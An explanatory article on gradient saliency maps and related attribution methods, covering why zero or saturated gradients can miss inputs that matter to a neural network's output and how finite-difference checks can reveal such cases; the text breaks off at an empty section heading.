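# Simple gradient saliency and why it can miss inputs that matter

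## What a gradient saliency map measures

Gradient saliency scores each input of a trained model, usually a neural network, by how strongly one of the model's outputs responds to a very small change in that input. For an image classifier, it gives a score for every pixel, and a picture of those scores is a saliency map. For a language model, it gives a score for every token (a word or part of a word) in the text before the prediction.

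Gradient saliency is an attribution method, meaning that it takes a model and a single input and returns one score for each feature of that input. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that, for any attribution method, an input with d features has d unknown scores and only one prediction to constrain them, so infinitely many sets of scores would fit. Which set counts as right depends on what it means for a feature to matter.

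| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | A score for each input or internal component, expressing how much it matters to one output | In a spam filter, "prize" scores 0.6 and "hello" 0.1 |
| Derivative | The change in output per unit of change in one input, for a very small change | For f(x) = x² at x = 3 it is 6: moving x to 3.01 raises f by about 0.06 |
| Gradient | The list of derivatives, one for each input | For f = 2x₁ + x₂² at (1, 3) it is (2, 6) |
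| Norm | A single number for the size of a list | (3, −4) has Euclidean norm 5; its infinity norm, the largest absolute value, is 4 |
| ReLU | Rectified linear unit, a network component that computes max(z, 0) | 3 gives 3, and −3 gives 0 |
| Logit | A classifier's raw score for a class | Cat 2, dog 0 |
| Softmax | The formula that turns logits into probabilities: exponentiate each, then divide by the sum | e² / (e² + e⁰) ≈ 0.88 for cat |
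| Probability | The share between 0 and 1 that a class receives; the shares add up to 1 | Cat 0.88, dog 0.12 |
| Baseline | The comparison input against which one measures a change | A black image |

### The 2013 procedure

The usual form of the method comes from Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman's *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013). They applied it to a convolutional network, a type of network suited to images, which they had trained on 1.2 million photographs to tell 1,000 classes apart. The procedure takes one image and has four steps.

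1. Choose a class, normally the one with the highest score, and take its logit as the output to explain. (Taking the probability instead can give a different map.)
2. Run the image through the network, then run one backward pass to obtain the derivative of that logit with respect to every number in the image.
3. Take the absolute value of each derivative.
4. A colour pixel now has three values, for red, green and blue. Keep the largest as the pixel's score.

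The backward pass is the same computation that trains a network, except that the weights stay fixed and the derivatives are taken with respect to the input. It starts at the output and works back to the input, multiplying the slopes along the way. For example, in a one-unit network with output 3·ReLU(2x₁ + x₂) and input (1, 1), the sum inside the ReLU is 3, which is positive, so the ReLU has slope 1. The derivative for x₁ is 3 × 1 × 2 = 6, and for x₂ it is 3 × 1 × 1 = 3. If the sum were negative, the ReLU would have slope 0 and both derivatives would be zero, whatever the weights.

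Published maps differ in the last two steps, so comparing them requires knowing which version each one uses. The software library Xplique follows the 2013 paper and writes the maximum over colour channels as an infinity norm. The library Captum returns the absolute derivative of each input value by default. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, square the derivatives, so that the scores add up to the squared norm of the gradient. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) mistakenly attributes a Euclidean norm over the colours to the 2013 paper, though that norm is a fairly common variant. The choice can reverse the ranking of two pixels. A pixel with derivatives (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) scores 0.5 by the maximum and 0.87 by the Euclidean norm, while a pixel with (0.6, 0, 0) scores 0.6 by both.

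All of these versions discard the gradient's sign, so a pixel that would raise the score if it became brighter looks the same as one that would lower it. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) therefore left saliency maps out of their comparison of attribution methods in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*.

The maps carry information about where an object is. Simonyan and colleagues used the pixels with the top 5% of scores as a sample of the object and those with the bottom 30% as a sample of the background, and let a colour-segmentation algorithm fill in the rest. In a 2013 contest to draw boxes around objects, this method had an error of 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, but its network was trained without any boxes. They added the segmentation step because they suspected that a map might cover only the most distinctive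 part of an object. For the same reason, a low score is not good evidence that a pixel is irrelevant.

### From a linear model to a deep network

Simonyan and colleagues justify the procedure by starting with a linear model, in which the score for a class is S(I) = w·I + b. Here I is the image as a list of pixel values, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. Each pixel has one weight, and they take the size of that weight as the pixel's importance.

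A deep network's score is a highly nonlinear function of the image, so the network has no fixed list of weights with one for each pixel. Gradient saliency therefore approximates the score near a particular image I₀ with a linear function, S(I) ≈ w·I + b, that has the same value and slope as the score at I₀. Its weights w are the derivatives of the score with respect to the pixels at I₀, and the saliency map shows their absolute values.

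The linear approximation becomes less informative about the network as the input moves away from I₀. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) explains that if the model were linear, raising an input by one would change the output by the value of the derivative. For a curved function, this prediction becomes inaccurate as the step grows, and the derivative can even be zero where a larger step would change the output substantially.

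Simonyan and colleagues also give a second interpretation, which doesn't depend on a linear model, that the pixels with large derivatives are those that need to change least to affect the score most. They then say that such pixels can be expected to lie on the object, but this is a hope about trained networks and doesn't follow from the mathematics.

### Explanation vectors

Gradients were used to explain single predictions before image saliency maps existed. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) defined the explanation vector of a data point. For a classifier with two classes, it is the gradient of the positive class's probability at that point. They kept the sign of each entry, which shows whether a small increase in the feature would raise (positive) or lower (negative) the probability. The absolute value gives the strength of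 the influence.

For more than two classes, their definition differentiates the probability that the point does *not* belong to its predicted class, so a positive entry means that increasing the feature makes the predicted class less likely. Some classifiers output only a label, so they have no probability to differentiate. For these, they fitted a smooth probabilistic model to the classifier's own labels and took the gradient of that model.

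Their most substantial test came from drug discovery. They trained a model to predict whether a chemical compound causes mutations in DNA, describing each compound by counts of 142 molecular substructures, and computed explanation vectors for 4,512 test compounds. They then ranked the substructures by average derivative. Nine of the ten substructures that chemists already knew to cause mutations came near the top, with a mean rank of 19. The five known to counteract them had a mean rank of 138. Epoxides, a group of substructures, usually make a compound mutagenic, but their derivatives were just below zero in almost all the steroids that contained them. This matches what toxicologists had established in the 1980s, that epoxides don't have this effect in steroids. These results are good evidence that signed derivatives can recover real relationships between inputs and outcomes, at least in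 a model with smooth probabilities and features that a chemist might add or remove. The same paper also discusses what to do when the derivative is zero.

### Gradient times input

Even in a linear model, which has no curvature, a feature's weight alone doesn't determine how much the feature contributed to a particular prediction. A feature with a large weight contributes nothing if its value is zero. Unofficial Google Data Science's *Attributing a deep network’s prediction to its input features* explains that people who inspect linear models in practice multiply each weight by the feature's value. These products add up to the prediction, apart from the constant term.

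Gradient times input extends this to networks. The score of feature i is its value times its derivative, xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ, usually with the sign kept. Shrikumar and colleagues introduced it in 2016 because it made image maps visibly better, and described it as a linear estimate of how the output changes when the input goes to zero. In symbols, f(x) − f(0) ≈ x₁·∂f/∂x₁ + … + x_d·∂f/∂x_d. A positive score estimates how much the output would fall if the feature were zero. Because the estimate uses the slope at only one point, it can be wrong. For f(x) = x² at x = 3, the score is 3 × 6 = 18, but setting x to zero lowers the output by 9.

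Zero is thus an implicit baseline, and its meaning depends on the data preprocessing. The baseline is a black image if black pixels have the value zero, or the average input if preprocessing subtracts the average from every input, as is common.

### Sensitivity and contribution

All of these quantities are exact in a linear model, so it is the best place to see that they measure different things. Ancona and colleagues use a model of an investor's capital after ten years, C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts put into two investments.

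| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Sum invested | $100,000 | $1,000 |
| Derivative | 1.05 | 10 |
| Actual gain from one more dollar | $1.05 | $10 |
| Actual loss if the sum were zero | $105,000 | $10,000 |
| Gradient times input | $105,000 | $10,000 |

(The source text gives the last product for x₂ as $1,000, but it must be $10,000 for the total to be $115,000.) The derivative predicts the actual effect at any scale, so another $500 in x₂ brings exactly $5,000. Gradient times input also matches the actual loss exactly, but it ranks the two inputs in the opposite order. An investor can use the derivatives to decide where to put the next dollar, which is x₂, and the products to see where the $115,000 came from, which is mostly x₁.

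The derivative measures sensitivity, the effect of a tiny change to the current input. The product of the derivative and the input measures contribution, the effect of the input's current value compared with a baseline. Ancona and colleagues call these local and global attribution. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) uses the same terms and recommends comparing methods only within each group. The terms can be confusing because many other authors use "global" for a description of a model's behaviour over a whole dataset.

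Sensitivity and contribution also have different units, as *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) points out. Sensitivity is measured in units of output per unit of input, and contribution in units of output. If x₂ is measured in cents instead of dollars, its derivative drops from 10 to 0.10, below that of x₁, but its contribution is still $10,000. Rankings by sensitivity therefore mean little unless the inputs share a scale, as pixels do.

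That paper's example is Y = sin(X₁) + cos(X₂) at the point (0, 0). The derivatives with respect to X₁ and X₂ are 1 and 0, so X₁ has the higher sensitivity. The terms are 0 and 1, so X₂ supplies the whole output if its contribution is taken to be the value of the cosine term. Relative to a baseline of X₂ = 0, however, X₂ contributes nothing, because the input is already at the baseline. A claim about contribution therefore needs to specify the comparison.

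Montavon and colleagues distinguish the question "what makes this image more/less a car?", which sensitivity analysis addresses, from the question of what makes it a car. Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, consider a photograph in which yellow flowers hide part of a rooster. Changing the flower pixels could reveal more of the bird and raise the rooster score, so a sensitivity map may highlight the flowers even though the network recognised the rooster by its comb and wattle.

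Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, compared sensitivity with gradient times input and its close relatives in a network trained to forecast the Lorenz-63 system. This is a set of three equations whose state circles one of two lobes and jumps between them chaotically. Near the crossing point, where the variables x and y are both close to zero, a small change in either determines which lobe comes next, so the derivatives peak. Gradient times input gives x and y almost no weight there because it multiplies the derivatives by values near zero. Over 500 sampled states, the correlation between the sensitivity scores and those of the other methods lay between −0.08 and 0.02. With signs ignored, it rose to 0.35 at most. The network's forecasts were nearly perfect, so poor training can't explain the disagreement. Sensitivity is the natural quantity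 for a forecaster concerned about errors in the starting conditions, and meteorologists computed it from their physical models long before they had neural networks.

### Why the method is still in use

People use gradients mainly because they are quick to compute. One forward and one backward pass give the derivatives for every input. The direct alternative is to change each input in turn and rerun the model each time, but a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. Ancona and colleagues mention a method of this kind that could take hours for a single image.

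This saving in computation matters even more with language models. In *ABLE*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) computed gradient times input for 239 models on 1,200 multiple-choice questions to map which models resemble each other. One of their two reasons for choosing this method was that it needs only a single pass per sample. Google teaches the plain gradient in a tutorial on finding the prompt tokens behind a model's answer. A model represents each token by a long list of numbers, its embedding, so the tutorial scores a token by the Euclidean norm of the derivatives with respect to those numbers.

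*Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this norm gives the largest shift in the output that a small step of fixed length in the embedding can produce. If the derivatives for a token are (3, −4), the norm is 5, and a step of length 0.01 moves the logit by at most about 0.05. The paper applies the norm to a small LLaMA model predicting a person's politics, and traces the word "liberal" back to "Columbia" and "conservative" to "the South". However, a step that small never turns one word into another, so the norm does not directly measure the effect of deleting "Columbia".

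The other advantage is that the user doesn't have to choose a baseline. A black image may work for a photograph, but Higgs and colleagues note that the options for a weather forecast include the average for the day, a reference forecast and another run of the same model, and that the user asks a different question with each one. Captum's *algorithms comparison matrix* lists both saliency and gradient times input as needing no baseline. This is fully true of saliency, but gradient times input has a baseline of zero built into its formula.

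## How the gradient can be zero when the output depends on the input

An input can matter even when its derivative is zero, because the output may still respond to a larger change. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes a saliency map as the effect of infinitesimal changes to each pixel independently. Such a map does not measure the effect of larger changes or of changing two pixels together.

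### Three functions with a gradient of zero

| | Function | Input | Output | Gradient | Output after setting one input to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: turning point | f(x) = (x − 1)² | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B: plateau | f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C: comparison case | f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ − x₂)² | (1, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) | 1, for either input |

Function A is a parabola with its lowest point at x = 1. Its derivative, 2(x − 1), is negative to the left of that point, zero at it, and positive to the right. Any change to the input from x = 1 raises the output, and setting x to 0 raises it by 1.

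Function B comes from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017). Below x = 1 the ReLU is active and f(x) = x, so the slope is 1. From x = 1 upwards the ReLU gives 0 and the output stays at 1. An input of 2 is in this flat region, so the gradient there is zero. Raising the input from 2 has no effect, and lowering it changes the output only once it falls below 1. Setting it to 0 lowers the output by 1.

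Function C measures whether two inputs match. Its derivatives, 2(x₁ − x₂) and −2(x₁ − x₂), are both zero when the inputs are equal. Setting either input to 0 raises the output by 1, but setting both to 0 leaves it unchanged, because they still match.

Gradient saliency and gradient times input both give every input in the table a score of 0, the same score they give an input that the function ignores. Sundararajan and colleagues use B to show that gradients violate a condition they call Sensitivity(a), which requires a non-zero score for a feature when an input and a baseline differ only in that feature and give different outputs. Gradients also violate it for A with a baseline of 0, and for C with a baseline of (0, 1). The condition doesn't apply to C with a baseline of (0, 0), because both features differ and the outputs are equal.

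These zero gradients correctly measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in the input, and they are wrong only if used to measure how much the input contributes relative to a baseline of 0.

A zero derivative is harder to notice when another input has a nonzero one. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* gives a function of two inputs, a and b, that rises with only one of them at a time, and which one depends on the distance between them. At (20, 11.9) the output is 16 and the gradient is (1, 0), so b seems irrelevant. But raising b to 15.9 raises the output to 18. The gradient misses this because b is in a small range where the output is flat, only 0.1 from the edge of that range. Just past the edge, at (20, 12.1), the output is 16.1 and the gradient is (0, 1), so a seems irrelevant instead.

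### What the linear approximation leaves out

Taylor's theorem gives the exact size of the error in a linear approximation. If a function has a second derivative everywhere between x and x + h, then

f(x + h) = f(x) + f′(x)·h + ½·f″(ξ)·h²

where ξ is some point between x and x + h. The first two terms are the linear approximation, and the third is the remainder. In A, f′(1) is 0 and the second derivative is 2 everywhere, so a step of h = −1 gives f(0) = 0 + 0 + ½ × 2 × 1 = 1. The remainder is the whole effect. It also explains why the derivative misses this effect: the remainder shrinks with the square of the step, so a step of 0.01 changes the output by only 0.0001.

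With several inputs, the Hessian, the table of all second derivatives, replaces f″. For C, it has 2 on the diagonal and −2 elsewhere, so the remainder for steps h₁ and h₂ is h₁² − 2h₁h₂ + h₂². Changing one input by −1 gives a remainder of 1. Changing both by −1 gives 1 − 2 + 1 = 0, because the middle term, which involves both inputs, cancels the other two.

The same identity applies to language models. In *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) prove that when one uses the gradient to estimate how masking earlier tokens changes a token's log-probability, the error is exactly the size of the second-order remainder, provided that the function is smooth enough between the original and masked inputs. Masking a word changes the embeddings a lot, and for a given amount of curvature, the largest possible error grows with the square of that change.

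*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) considers attribution methods that satisfy Sensitivity, completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the scores add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. Linearity means that the scores for a weighted sum of models are the weighted sum of their scores. For a sufficiently smooth model, the scores from any such method equal gradient times input plus a remainder, which is zero if the model is linear. In A, with a baseline of 0, completeness requires a score of f(1) − f(0) = −1. Gradient times input is 0, so the remainder is the entire score.

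How much the remainder matters in a trained network varies from image to image. In *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with Nonlinear Saliency Maps*, Rosenzweig, Cvetković and Rosenzweig (2021) altered images step by step to raise the score of a chosen class, either reusing the gradient from the original image or recomputing it at each step. For some images the original gradient was good enough. In another case, the network gave a photograph of a hummingbird on a feeder a 0.06% probability of showing a whistle. The original gradient highlighted both the bird and the feeder, while the recomputed one highlighted only the feeder. The comparison covers only a few pictures, judged by eye, but it shows that a linear approximation can mislead even when its slopes are not zero.

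### Why a plateau is harder than a turning point

In A, the second derivative at the input shows the effect that the first derivative misses. In B, the derivatives of every order are zero at x = 2, so a Taylor approximation around that point predicts a constant output of 1, however many terms it has. B's slope changes only at x = 1, where it jumps from 1 to 0, and the derivatives at x = 2 contain no information about that jump. The remainder formula above doesn't apply to B because B has no second derivative at x = 1.

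The gradient doesn't show how close the input is to the corner. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019), which also uses B as an example, notes that the gradient of a piecewise linear function is constant within each linear region. The derivative of B is therefore the same at x = 1.01 and x = 100, although lowering the input by 0.02 changes the output only in the first case.

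Pramanik and colleagues give an example with two inputs, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) at (0, 0). The sum inside the ReLU is −2, so the output and both derivatives are 0. Raising x₁ to 2.1 makes the output 0.1. The second derivatives at (0, 0) are also zero, so the Hessian there is no more informative than the gradient.

Many plateaus in networks are only approximately flat. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) use the function f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x) at x = 1. Moving the input from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.993, but the slope at x = 1 is 0.034. They call this saturation, meaning that the derivative is close to zero around the input although the output depends on the input over a wider range.

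Here the higher derivatives do contain the missing information, but recovering it takes many of them. For the step from x = 1 back to 0, the linear approximation predicts a fall of 0.034, and adding the second derivative raises this to 0.118. Five terms give 0.609, and ten give 0.98. A smooth plateau therefore behaves much like B in practice, even though its derivatives are not exactly zero.

If saturation shrinks all the derivatives by the same factor, the ranking of the inputs stays the same. The ranking can change when saturation affects some inputs more than others. For the function (1 − e^(−5x₁)) + 0.1·x₂ at (1, 1), the derivatives with respect to x₁ and x₂ are 0.034 and 0.1, so x₂ scores about three times as high as x₁. But setting x₁ to 0 lowers the output by 0.993, while setting x₂ to 0 lowers it by only 0.1.

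### The three clusters of Baehrens and colleagues

This problem has been known since gradients were first used to explain single predictions. In the paper that introduced explanation vectors, Baehrens and colleagues ask, "What can we do, if the derivative is zero?" Their example is a two-dimensional data set with three clusters side by side. The middle cluster belongs to one class and the two outer clusters to the other, so only the horizontal coordinate affects the classification.

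At the centre of the middle cluster, the probability of the predicted class is at its maximum. Moving a point left or right makes that class less likely, so the horizontal derivative is zero. The vertical derivative is zero because the vertical coordinate has no influence. The explanation vector is therefore (0, 0), and the coordinate that determines the class gets the same score as the irrelevant one. Like A, this is a turning point, but it is a maximum rather than a minimum. The failure is awkward because one would look for a typical member of the class at the centre of a cluster.

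They suggest using the Hessian in this situation, but add that it gives no meaningful explanation where the probability is flat. In their appendix's example of such a plateau, they use a smooth probability model to imitate a classifier. The model's window width controls how much it smooths. The width that best reproduced the classifier's labels gave useful vectors at the class boundaries but zero vectors inside the classes. A larger width also gave non-zero vectors inside the classes, pointing towards the other class, but at a still larger width some vectors pointed in the wrong direction. Smoothing can remove the zeros, but the gradient then describes a smoother function than the classifier.

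### Telling the cases apart

One can distinguish these cases by changing the input in steps of different sizes and rerunning the model. Three quantities are useful for each input x and step h:

- **Left slope:** L = (f(x) − f(x − h)) / h
- **Right slope:** R = (f(x + h) − f(x)) / h
- **Second difference:** S = (R − L) / h, an estimate of the second derivative

The procedure is as follows.

1. Select the inputs to check, such as those with a score near zero that an expert would expect to matter. Checking everything is rarely practical, because each step size takes two extra runs of the model per input.
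2. Choose several step sizes, from a small one up to the largest realistic change. For an ordinary digital image, the smallest possible change is one of 255 brightness levels, and the largest turns a black pixel white or the reverse.
3. Compute L, R and S for each step size, with all other inputs fixed.
4. Change inputs together as well, and compare the joint effect with the sum of the separate effects.

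The next table gives the results of step 3 for a small input change of 0.01 and for setting the input to 0. It includes two more cases, the sharp-cornered turning point of |x − 1| at x = 1 and an input that the function ignores.

| Case | L and R at h = 0.01 | S at h = 0.01 | L and R for the step to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: turning point | −0.01 and 0.01 | 2 | −1 and 1 |
| Sharp turning point | −1 and 1 | 200 | −1 and 1 |
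| B: plateau | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0.5 and 0 |
| Smooth plateau | 0.035 and 0.033 | −0.17 | 0.993 and 0.007 |
| C: one input changed | −0.01 and 0.01 | 2 | −1 and 1 |
| Ignored input | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 |

Slopes with opposite signs indicate a turning point. If the turning point is smooth, the slopes shrink in proportion to the step, while S stays roughly constant. If it is sharp, the slopes stay the same as the step shrinks, and S grows.

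Sharp turning points also produce zeros in trained networks. *Attributions Beyond Neural Networks* (2022) computed saliency for a network that had learned a function containing absolute values. The function's derivative is undefined at each corner, but the network had learned a slightly rounded version, so its saliency was 0 at the corners and quickly returned to its normal value on either side.

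On a plateau, both slopes are zero or nearly zero for small steps, and at least one of them grows once the step is large enough. The step size at which this happens shows the distance to the edge, which is 1 in B. An ignored input gives the same results as a plateau wider than the largest step, so the checks can show that an input matters but can't prove that it doesn't.

A gradient estimated with a single step size can easily mislead. *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026) estimates gradients for a model made of decision trees that looks for malicious components in circuits. It raises each of five features by 0.01 and divides the change in the predicted probability by 0.01. The output of a decision tree is constant except where a feature crosses a threshold, so the estimate is zero unless a threshold lies within that step. If one does, the estimate is a hundred times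 the jump in probability. A jump of 0.2 would give an estimate of 20, while a larger jump just beyond the step would give 0.

Very small steps have two other drawbacks. First, a ReLU network is piecewise linear, so it can only approximate the curve of A with straight segments, and S is zero until the step is long enough to cross from one segment to another. Second, S divides small differences between outputs by h², which magnifies rounding errors. In 32-bit arithmetic, an output near 1 is accurate to about seven digits, so with a step of 0.001, rounding alone can change S by 0.1 or more.

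Changing one input at a time can't distinguish C from A because their rows in the table are identical. Step 4 is meant to tell them apart.

| Function and change | First input alone | Second input alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| C: (x₁ − x₂)² from (1, 1), to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (x₁ − 1)² + (x₂ − 1)² from (1, 1), to 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) from (0, 0), to 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| x₁·x₂ from (0, 0), to 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

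In the second row, the two inputs have separate turning points, and their effects add up. In C, the joint effect is smaller than the sum of the separate effects because the inputs move in the same direction and still match. If one goes to 0 and the other to 2, the output rises to 4, which is more than that sum, so it is worth trying both directions. In the last two rows, changing either input alone has no effect, even with a large step, but changing both together does.

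Joint checks take a lot of computation. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has over 11 billion pairs of input values, so in practice one has to choose pairs or groups where there is reason to expect an interaction, such as the two sentences that a model compares.

### Where each case occurs in networks

An inactive ReLU is the simplest source of a plateau, and B is an example. In *BitSparse*, a paper about saving memory during training, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how common inactive units are in two language models that use squared ReLUs. In the feed-forward layers of Nemotron-H, which has 8 billion parameters, 92.7% of activations were exactly zero. In a much smaller model, the proportion rose from about 50% at the start of training to 82%. The gradient through each of these inactive units is exactly zero.

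This doesn't mean that 92.7% of the input tokens have a gradient of zero. A token influences the output through many units and through connections that bypass the feed-forward layers, and its gradient is zero only if all these routes are blocked or cancel out. But the gradient leaves out the effect of inactive units that would switch on if the token changed.

According to *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025), current language models typically use SiLU or GELU, smooth relatives of the ReLU whose activations are not strictly zero. Where these functions flatten out, the gradient is therefore usually close to zero rather than exactly zero. SiLU, which multiplies its input by a number between 0 and 1 that grows with the input, does have a gradient of exactly zero at its minimum, where the input is about −1.28. The gradient can also be nearly zero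 when output probabilities saturate, or when attention saturates and one token receives nearly all the weight.

Such zeros can affect a whole map. *Null importance* (2026) compares attribution methods on images and finds that the saliency maps for correctly predicted samples are close to zero because the gradients vanish. Gradient times input becomes zero in the same cases. A nearly blank map is easy to notice in the raw values, but software that rescales every map to the same brightness range can hide it.

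**Turning points.** A unit that responds most strongly to one particular pattern has a turning point at that pattern. The drug-discovery model of Baehrens and colleagues compares each compound with stored training examples using the function exp(−w(x − xᵢ)²), where xᵢ is a stored value and w sets the width. When the input equals the stored value, the response is 1 and its derivative is zero, even though moving the input one unit away lowers the response to 0.37 if w = 1.

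Language models contain similar responses. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. They found ten features that track the number of characters in the current line, each active over a limited range. For example, one responds to counts of roughly 35 to 55, and another to counts of 45 to 65. They didn't study saliency, but when a feature's activation rises and then falls as the count increases, its gradient with respect to the count is zero at the peak, even though the feature depends on the count. Usually two features are active at once, and they peak at different counts, so the gradient through the group can still be non-zero.

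The same model also has to compare the current character count with the line width. Gurnee and colleagues found that some attention heads, which move information between tokens, respond most strongly when the line width exceeds the count by a certain amount. This is a version of C in which the turning point is at a fixed difference instead of an exact match. At the peak, a small change in either number has almost no effect, and changing both by the same amount leaves the difference unchanged.

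One of these heads gives similar outputs for 5 and for 17 remaining characters. Changing the count from 5 to 17 in a single step would therefore show almost no effect, although the output changes in between. A user can detect this change by testing intermediate values. The model distinguishes the two counts by combining several heads that peak at different distances.

Models that score the similarity of two texts or images are a more familiar example of comparison. *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (2020) describes models that turn each input into a list of features and take the dot product, which multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. The gradient of x₁·x₂ with respect to x₁ is x₂, so it is zero only when x₂ is zero, whether or not the inputs match. Cosine similarity scales both lists to length 1 before taking the dot product. It reaches its maximum when the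 lists match, so its gradient is zero there, as in C.

In both versions, the effect of a feature in one input depends on the other input, so a separate score for each feature can't fully describe the comparison. The 2020 paper therefore scores pairs of features, one from each input, and *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models* (2024) applies the same approach to language models.

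## Choosing which output to differentiate

The choice of output can make the gradient nearly zero even when the inputs matter a lot to the prediction. The 2013 saliency procedure differentiates a class's logit, but some implementations use the probability, log-probability or training loss instead. These quantities have very different slopes when a prediction is confident. Switching between them usually takes one line of code, so it makes sense to check this choice before changing the attribution method.

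### Probabilities and log-probabilities

With two classes, the softmax depends only on z, the first class's logit minus the second's. It gives the first class the probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which is the logistic function. The slope of p with respect to z is p(1 − p), and the slope of log p is 1 − p.

| Logit difference z | Probability p | Slope of p | Slope of log p |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.000045 | 0.000045 | 0.99995 |
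| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.105 | 0.119 |
| 5 | 0.9933 | 0.0066 | 0.0067 |
| 10 | 0.999955 | 0.000045 | 0.000045 |

Suppose that raising a pixel by one unit raises z by 3. The derivative of p with respect to that pixel is then 3 × 0.105 = 0.315 at z = 2, but only 0.00014 at z = 10. Lowering the pixel by 4 units from z = 10 brings z down to −2 and p down to 0.12, whereas under the linear approximation p would fall by only about 0.0005.

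The probability saturates near both 0 and 1, while the log-probability saturates only when the probability is near 1. Switching to the log-probability is therefore little help in practice, because people often want explanations of confident predictions. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, is the negative log-probability of the correct class, so it saturates in the same way. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, show that its slope with respect to each logit is the predicted probability minus the target, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The slope therefore approaches zero as the model becomes certain of the correct class.

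With more than two classes, the gradient of the log-probability of class c is a weighted sum over the other classes k:

∂log p_c/∂x = Σ p_k · (∂z_c/∂x − ∂z_k/∂x)

If a model gives cat 0.999, dog 0.0009 and car 0.0001, the cat-dog contrast has nine times the weight of the cat-car contrast, but the weights add up to only 0.001. The gradient of the probability is the same sum multiplied by p_c, so for any one image the two maps have the same pattern and differ only in scale. This explains why Lerma and Lucas could barely see a difference between them when they tried both with Grad-CAM, which combines a network's internal feature maps, weighted using gradients, into a coarse heatmap.

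With two classes, saturation multiplies every derivative by the same factor, so rescaling can restore the map. But scores from different images are no longer comparable. In an average over images, an image with z = 2 has about 2,300 times the weight of one with z = 10. Rounding can also make the map impossible to recover by rescaling. At z = 18, 32-bit arithmetic rounds p to exactly 1, so software that then computes p(1 − p) gets zero.

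### How squared error misled a pruning method

Researchers ran into this problem long before saliency maps, in work on removing unneeded units from networks. In *Skeletonization* (1988–89), Mozer and Smolensky defined a unit's relevance as the network's error without the unit minus its error with it. Measuring this directly takes a separate pass through the training data for every unit, so they looked for an approximation.

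They imagined multiplying each unit's activity by a coefficient α, which is 1 for a normal unit and 0 for a removed one. A unit's relevance is E(α = 0) − E(α = 1), where E is the error, and they estimated it as −∂E/∂α at α = 1. One backward pass gives this derivative for all units. By the chain rule, this estimate equals the unit's activity times the derivative of the error with respect to that activity, with the sign reversed, so apart from the sign it is gradient times input applied to a unit inside the network.

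The estimate depends on the error measure. For a target t and an output o, the squared error (t − o)² has a slope of −2(t − o) with respect to o, which goes to zero as training succeeds. The absolute error |t − o| has a slope of −1 or 1, however small the remaining error. Mozer and Smolensky therefore trained their networks with squared error but ran a separate backward pass with absolute error to measure relevance.

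They tested both versions on a task with a general rule and one exception. The network had four binary inputs, A to D, and had to switch its output on if A and B were both on, or if all four inputs were off. With two hidden units, training produced one unit that responded to the rule and one that responded to the exception. By their count, the rule unit accounts for 15 of the 16 possible inputs and the exception unit for one, so the rule unit should have the higher relevance. These are the mean estimates, with the absolute-error figures averaged over 100 training runs:

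| Error function | Rule unit | Exception unit |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.029 | 0.033 |
| Absolute error | 1.49 | 0.17 |

Squared error put the two units in the wrong order by a small margin. The network always learned the exception last, so the exception had the largest remaining error when training stopped. If the remaining error is 0.01 on an ordinary case and 0.2 on the exception, the slopes of the squared error have sizes 0.02 and 0.4, and the exception counts 20 times as much. With absolute error, both slopes have size 1. Even a tie would have been badly wrong, since absolute error gave the rule unit almost nine times the relevance of the other. The standard errors for the absolute-error figures were only 0.003 and 0.005.

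Absolute error fixes the ranking here, but the estimates can still be far too small. In another of their tasks, a network needed only one of its four inputs. Removing that input raised the error by 5.36, but the derivative-based estimate was 0.46. One likely reason is that the output unit's squashing function flattens as the output approaches −1 or 1, whichever error function is used. The ranking was still good enough for pruning. On a task with seven inputs that can be solved with only two, removing the lowest-ranked inputs left a sufficient pair in all 100 runs, whereas random removal would do so 9.5% of the time.

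*Neural Smithing* (Reed and Marks, 1999) describes later pruning methods that use second derivatives because the gradient of the error is close to zero in a well-trained network.

### Blank maps for confident predictions

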